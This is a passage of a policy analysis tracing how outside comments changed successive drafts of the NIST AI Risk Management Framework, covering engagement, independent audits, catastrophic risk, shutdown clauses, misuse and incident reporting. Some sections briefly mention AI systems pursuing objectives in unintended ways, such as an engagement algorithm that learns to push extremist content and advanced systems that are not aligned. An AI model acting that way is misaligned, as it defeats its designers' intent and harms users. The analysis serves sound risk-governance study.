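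In version 1.0, NIST removed the word "consultative" but gave affected people and other outside groups much the same role, writing that they inform the framework's primary audience. It added "members of impacted communities" to the people who carry out AI design, but weakened its language on engagement elsewhere. According to the second draft, the Map function "necessitates" engagement with external stakeholders. According to version 1.0, such engagement enhances the work and may vary with the system's risk and the organisation's policies. The Core contains no outcome on consent or payment for data.

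The ACLU was more successful on appeals. NIST had previously mentioned them only as part of monitoring plans after deployment. In version 1.0 it added Measure 3.3, under which end users and affected communities can report problems and "appeal system outcomes", and the organisation uses this feedback to evaluate the system. The Bipartisan Policy Center and the ACM reviewers had also asked for similar routes. A rejected job applicant could use such a process to challenge a decision, but Measure 3.3 does not include a right to opt out or to correct the data.

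NIST's provisions on engagement under Govern became less specific with each draft. In the initial draft, Govern 5 called for processes to ensure that organisations took full account of "diversity, equity, inclusion, accessibility, and cultural considerations" from affected people. Avanade complained that neither of its two subcategories supported this aim. In the second draft, NIST removed the mismatch by changing the category to "robust stakeholder engagement" instead of writing subcategories that fitted the original. The change is consistent with Avanade's criticism, but Avanade had not asked NIST to drop the aim.

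In Govern 5.1 of version 1.0, NIST replaced "external stakeholder feedback" with feedback from people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". A company could now follow Govern 5.1 partly by asking another department. Affected communities are still among the "relevant AI actors" the category covers, but so are trade associations and standards bodies.

Govern 3, on workforce diversity, changed less. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued in 2021 that leaders from a majority group may not notice a system's bias against a minority. NIST included the category in the initial draft. In the second draft, it added accessibility and tied the category to the whole of AI risk management. In version 1.0, it kept the category but shortened the main subcategory, removing the explanation that diverse teams help systems serve more than "a narrow subset of users". It also removed the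 reference to including external personnel.

### Independent assessment

NIST's initial draft put independent assessment under the Map function. An organisation was to establish that a system's benefits outweighed its risks. "Ideally", an independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers would make that evaluation. These evaluators would also consult affected communities.

The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that NIST had not made clear who should audit a system during development and after deployment. In the second draft, NIST moved the provision to Measure 1.3. It removed "ideally" and called for regular assessments, which made independence an ongoing part of the work. But the new wording listed internal experts first and asked only that they or independent assessors be "involved". The assessments also now covered measurement methods and controls rather than the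 basic question of whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

NIST weakened the provision again in version 1.0. It now calls for organisations to consult affected communities and other outsiders "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company willing to accept more risk can consult fewer people. NIST also changed its statement that independent review "improves the effectiveness of testing" to "can improve". Color Of Change had wanted auditors whom the company did not choose, but a company can satisfy the final text using only its own staff.

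### Whether to build a system at all

More accurate facial recognition can make surveillance more effective, so reducing a system's errors does not always reduce its harm. The *Comment of 20 Organizations in Response to NIST SP 1270* (2021), whose signatories included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that many AI systems do intolerable harm "in any hands".

NIST accepted a version of this argument in the initial draft, writing that even if a system satisfies measures of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". It removed that remark from the second draft, along with a passage on cases where the question is whether anyone should build the system "at all". It replaced them with a warning that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to disabled people. A company can often fix that problem by improving the product, but doing so would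 not answer an objection to the product's existence.

NIST narrowed a related outcome under the Manage function. In the initial draft, organisations were to assess whether AI was "the right tool to solve the given problem". In the second draft, they were to determine whether the system achieved its intended purpose and should proceed. The second wording is narrower because a surveillance system can achieve its owner's purpose and still be the wrong tool.

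NIST still addressed the question in the second draft, where it wrote that everyone involved shares responsibility for deciding whether AI is appropriate or necessary. It also kept a separate provision on halting the most dangerous systems. The ACLU wanted more guidance on whether to build, including on "non-AI alternatives". In version 1.0, NIST changed "viable alternative systems" under Manage 2.1 to "viable non-AI alternative systems". The new wording closely matches the ACLU's, and it means an organisation can no longer meet the outcome by comparing one AI product with another.

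### Environmental impact and the 2025 instruction

The Core in NIST's initial draft had no environmental outcome. Avanade asked whether NIST could mention AI's energy use and the mining behind AI hardware, and suggested treating these as known impacts instead of potential risks. The difference matters because a company doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to use electricity when it certainly will.

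In the second draft, NIST added an outcome on assessing and documenting the environmental impact of training and managing models. Avanade had asked NIST to address this subject, but had proposed treating it differently. It replied that a driverless vehicle hitting an animal is a risk, while the energy needed for training is a cost. NIST kept the outcome in version 1.0 as Measure 2.12, limited it to impacts identified under Map, and listed the environmental effects of computing among the risks AI shares with other software.

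In its *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024), Data & Society asked NIST to "preserve and expand the sociotechnical focus" of the framework in its companion for generative AI. By contrast, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change.

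Govern 3 is the most directly exposed provision because its heading names workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST also lists experts in those subjects among the people who carry out AI design. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the framework's two main parts, so the effect on Measure 2.12 depends on whether NIST reads "climate change" to include environmental impact generally. Fairness is better protected because Congress required the framework to define fairness and bias.

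NIST would publish a minor revision of the framework as version 1.1 and give a major one a new first number. The published copy of version 1.0 still contains Govern 3 and Measure 2.12, but this does not show that they are current, because version 1.0 would keep the same wording even after NIST had replaced it.

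## The case for addressing catastrophic risk, misuse and incidents

Civil rights groups wrote mainly about harm that AI was already doing to identifiable people. Other commenters, most of them university researchers, asked NIST to also cover harm that might never happen but would be vast if it did. They also wanted organisations to consider uses that developers don't intend.

A group at UC Berkeley wrote to NIST in all four rounds. Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman, Mark Nitzberg and Brandie Nonnecke signed its letters on both drafts.

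### Why a general framework should cover rare disasters

An unlikely event can still be a serious risk if its consequences are large enough. Organisations may overlook such events because each sees only its own small share of the danger. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year. Each could reasonably put that failure near the bottom of its list of risks. But if the failures are independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the systems will fail disastrously in any given year.

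General-purpose models make the problem worse, because developers build many products on a single model such as GPT-3. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) warned in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that such models could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. If 1,000 organisations had all built on the same model, one flaw could make all their systems fail together. They added that these models have emergent properties, which can produce unexpected capabilities and risks.

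The Berkeley group also objected to NIST's remark in the initial draft that the framework would respond to new risks as they emerged "rather than enumerating all known risks in advance". The group argued that adapting later is not enough when an organisation already knows of a hazard whose effects would be catastrophic and irreversible. NIST removed the remark from the second draft, which is consistent with the objection, but did not use the group's proposed replacement.

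The group's most practical argument was that NIST already considered catastrophes in its security guidance. The Cybersecurity Framework refers users to a catalogue of security controls, which in turn refers them to SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risk. According to Barrett and colleagues, that guide's impact scale includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. This is good evidence that very large harms belong in general guidance, but weaker support for what the group wanted NIST to write about advanced AI, since the scale also covers disasters that affect only one organisation.

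Englander and Wang (2021) asked NIST to consult AI safety researchers directly, and listed organisations including Anthropic, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their submission to the RFI warned that an advanced system may satisfy its objective in a way nobody wanted, and that people may find out too late to prevent the harm. It also described races between companies or countries as perhaps the greatest factor in AI risk. If safety work is expensive or makes a product perform worse, competitors have a reason to do less of it. The submission suggested that treaties might be necessary, which a voluntary framework for individual organisations could not replace.

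Some of these researchers took part in NIST's workshops, though this does not show that NIST was acting on the request. CSET supplied a moderator for the first workshop, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, spoke at the second.

CSER, at Cambridge, made a similar case in its reply to the concept paper. It pointed out that the UK government's 2021 AI strategy took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. CSER also asked NIST not to let risks "fall through the cracks" just because nobody could yet measure them, and quoted the US Chamber of Commerce's request for guidance on such risks. The Chamber wanted guidance that would not hinder innovation, while CSER was worried that dangers would be left out.

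In version 1.0, NIST asked organisations to also document risks that they "cannot" measure, but they still have to decide what to do about those risks.

Most AI systems could not plausibly cause a disaster, which is one difficulty with the researchers' case. ITI cited software that finds defects on a factory floor or analyses weather data, and argued that treating such systems like those that affect people would burden companies for no benefit. NIST accepted much of this in version 1.0, writing that systems which interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data may deserve lower priority at first. But it added that they can still have "downstream safety or social implications". A system that balances load on a power grid may never interact with the public, but its failure could affect millions of people.

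### The wording on catastrophe and alignment

NIST's concept paper came close to what these researchers wanted. In it, NIST cited the evaluation of effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of the unique challenges of managing AI risk. It wrote that organisations facing catastrophic risks to society should consider the combined risk from improbable but serious effects, as well as "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means making a system behave as its designers intend.

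The passage matches earlier requests, though NIST did not say where it came from. The Berkeley group had asked in 2021 for guidance on risks that could have serious consequences for society but were improbable, systemic or beyond a company's usual time horizon. Englander and Wang had brought up catastrophic risk and the difficulty of specifying objectives.

CSER asked NIST to keep the passage in the first draft and develop it, but NIST removed it. The initial draft still gave large-scale harm to the financial system as an example, and noted that some risks may grow as AI systems evolve. Barrett and colleagues found no statement that clearly matched the removed passage and asked NIST to adapt it or insert it in full.

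NIST did not restore it. The concept paper had used the combination of long-term, improbable, systemic and severe effects to show what was unusual about AI. In the second draft, NIST instead wrote that the effects of AI, like those of other technologies, can be long- or short-term, probable or improbable, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact. NIST kept this more general version in January 2023.

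The reference to aligning advanced AI did not return either. In the summary of version 1.0, NIST wrote that responsible practices can help "align the decisions about AI system design, development, and uses" with intended aims and values. That sentence is about whether people make suitable decisions, whereas the reference in the concept paper was about whether a powerful system would do what people intended.

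In its September 2022 letter, UC Berkeley proposed that the Playbook have organisations ask what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objectives could encourage. Its example was a social media algorithm that learns to increase engagement by showing people extremist content. The algorithm achieves the objective its designers set, so a test of whether it increases engagement would not reveal the problem.

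### The instruction to stop

NIST did not restore the lost passage, but catastrophic risk reappeared in the second draft in a more practical form. NIST wrote that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" in some of the most dangerous cases, where negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

NIST had already written in the concept paper that the information gathered under Map could inform a decision "to stop development or to refrain from deployment". In its letter on the initial draft, the Berkeley group had asked for more on catastrophe but had not proposed an instruction to stop. The new clause came later and may owe something to the group's general argument. In its next letter, the group asked NIST to keep the clause and cited the precedent from SP 800-30 again.

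NIST kept the instruction to cease "in a safe manner" in version 1.0, but changed the words around it.

| Second draft | Version 1.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | Removes a qualification |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | Replaces a ranking with a limit |
| Lists three situations | Introduces the three with "such as" | Allows other reasons to stop |
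| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Excludes minor impacts |
| "sufficiently mitigated" | "sufficiently managed" | Allows responses other than reducing the risk |

The first three changes make the clause firmer or broader. Every organisation has a highest risk, even if that risk is trivial, so "unacceptable" is a more sensible reason to stop. But each organisation still largely decides what is unacceptable.

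The change to "managed" could weaken the condition for starting again. Under Manage 1.3, the options for responding to a risk include transferring it and accepting it. A company could claim to have managed a risk by buying insurance, even if the danger to everyone else had not changed. The word "sufficiently" makes that claim harder to defend, but NIST did not define it.

NIST also moved the clause from the discussion of risk tolerance to a new one on prioritisation. This closely matches Avanade's earlier comment on the second draft that "prioritization comes from risk measurement, not risk tolerance". Avanade did not object to the instruction to stop.

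ITI's letter on the same draft did not oppose the clause either. The closest it came was to say that missing data should not halt a technology. An organisation could accept both positions, because NIST's clause applies when catastrophic risks "are present". They would be harder to reconcile for a new model whose makers suspect a catastrophic risk but cannot measure it. NIST's neutral wording on unmeasured risks leaves the makers to decide whether to proceed.

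The clause is also less prominent than its wording might suggest, because NIST put it in the explanatory first part of the framework rather than among the outcomes in the Core. Manage 1.1 calls for organisations to decide whether development or deployment should proceed, but does not mention catastrophic risk. Manage 2.4 calls for ways to deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". A trading system that endangered a whole market while working as designed might not meet that description. A company that checked itself only against the Core could therefore miss the instruction to stop.

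NIST is now revising version 1.0. The 2025 instruction to remove certain subjects from the framework does not list catastrophic risk, so it gives NIST no direct reason to delete the clause.

### General-purpose systems and misuse

NIST built the Map function around the setting in which an organisation intends to use a system. That works well for software with one job, such as reading X-rays, but a language model can draft letters, write code, answer medical questions and help someone write fraudulent emails. CSER warned that focusing on a single "intended use" could cause organisations to miss risks. UC Berkeley asked NIST to write about "uses", "purposes" and "tasks" in the plural, and to have organisations identify other beneficial uses and "misuse/abuse cases".

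NIST made the first change in several places. Map 1.1 had covered a system's "intended purpose" in the second draft. In version 1.0 it covers "intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" and the positive and negative effects of the system's "uses". Map 2.1 likewise refers to "tasks" instead of a single task. These revisions closely match the Berkeley letter.

The request on misuse had a more limited effect. Under Map 5.1, organisations estimate the likelihood and size of each impact from evidence including "expected use", past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. Neither Map 5.1 nor Map 1.1 mentions misuse. The company with the language model might learn about fraudulent emails from incident reports, but no outcome under Map specifically covers how a criminal would use the model.

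NIST did address misuse in the explanatory text. The Berkeley group had suggested adding "(or abuse/misuse)" to a sentence on adversarial use, and NIST added "(or abuse or misuse)" there in version 1.0. It also wrote that broad perspectives can help organisations anticipate the risks of using systems "beyond intended use". Like the safety researchers, the trade association ITI had asked for Map to cover foreseeable unintended uses, though it suggested that NIST might leave the details to a later roadmap.

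The Berkeley group's request for testing before deployment was more successful. Measure 2.5 in the second draft called for showing that the "deployed product" was safe, which could have allowed testing to wait until after release. The group proposed "the product to be deployed". In version 1.0, NIST renumbered the outcome as Measure 2.6 and wrote that the "AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe". It made the same correction to the outcome on validity and reliability, which is now Measure 2.5. The new wording is very close to the group's proposal, although NIST had already written elsewhere in the second draft that organisations should test systems before deploying them.

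The safety outcome, like the one on fairness, covers only risks identified under Map, so an organisation that overlooked misuse there may not test for it. It also requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's own risk tolerance. NIST removed "physical or psychological harm" from its definition of safety, which now refers to danger to life, health, property or the environment.

CSET expected the next problem to be interactions between AI systems, which could damage the systems or create new safety problems. It suggested that NIST consider treating other AIs as actors. Two pricing programs, for example, might each work well in testing but push prices up when they respond to each other. NIST continued to list only people and organisations as actors, though it recognised interactions between systems as a source of risk. In the same letter, CSET said that moving Govern to the front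 was in line with its own recommendations, so the move probably matched a request from outside industry.

The Cambridge researchers had also asked for a Profile on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. In version 1.0, NIST added "cross-sectoral" profiles and named large language models as a possible subject. In July 2024, it published a profile for generative AI that returned to severe misuse, listing access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks.

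### Learning from incidents

Organisations can also learn about risks from each other's failures. Partnership on AI's *PAI Submits Response to NIST's Request for Information on AI Risk* (2021) presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Partnership, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, wanted developers to search the database for failures they might otherwise repeat.

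By the second draft, NIST had included public incident reports among the evidence for estimating impacts. In version 1.0, it added that documenting risks from "empirical evidence of incidents" improves safety. Both changes are consistent with the Partnership's submission, but neither passage names the database.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a community project, wanted NIST to help people describe weaknesses in AI systems as well as incidents, in which something has already gone wrong. In *AVID Response to the NIST AI RMF*, Butters (2022) recommended a broader definition of AI vulnerabilities than the one in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of security flaws in software. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice when a user phrases a question in a certain way may have no conventional fault in its code. Without a suitable definition, people who find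 such weaknesses have no common way to record them.

AVID also complained that NIST had not connected AI clearly enough to traditional security. In version 1.0, NIST added adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) to its list of common security concerns and referred readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance. These additions partly answer the complaint, but the security section still does not define an AI vulnerability.

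In every round from the concept paper onwards, ITI asked NIST to add a fifth function, Respond, for problems such as security breaches, unexpected harm and models whose performance declines over time. It acknowledged that Manage already included incident response, but argued that a separate function would give proper weight to having a plan. ITI pointed out that the Cybersecurity Framework separates Respond from Recover because the two involve different people and processes. It also suggested a database of good practice drawn from organisations' responses.

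NIST kept four functions and expanded Manage. In version 1.0 it added Manage 2.3, on responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk, and added "recovery" to the monitoring plans under Manage 4.1. It also added Manage 4.3, under which organisations track, respond to and recover from incidents and errors, and tell "relevant AI actors, including affected communities". These additions match much of what ITI wanted its proposed function to contain.

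NIST did less to help organisations learn from one another. CSER had suggested a function called Share, for exchanging information, good practice and new techniques. In 2021 the Berkeley group had asked for standard templates that developers could use voluntarily to report incidents. Govern 4.3 already called for practices that enable "identification of incidents, and information sharing", and NIST left it almost unchanged. The Core has no common format for incident reports or central place to send them. Under Manage 4.3, a hospital whose triage software missed an emergency would have reason to tell the vendor and the patients affected, but another hospital using the same software would hear about it only if someone decided that the second hospital was also a relevant actor.
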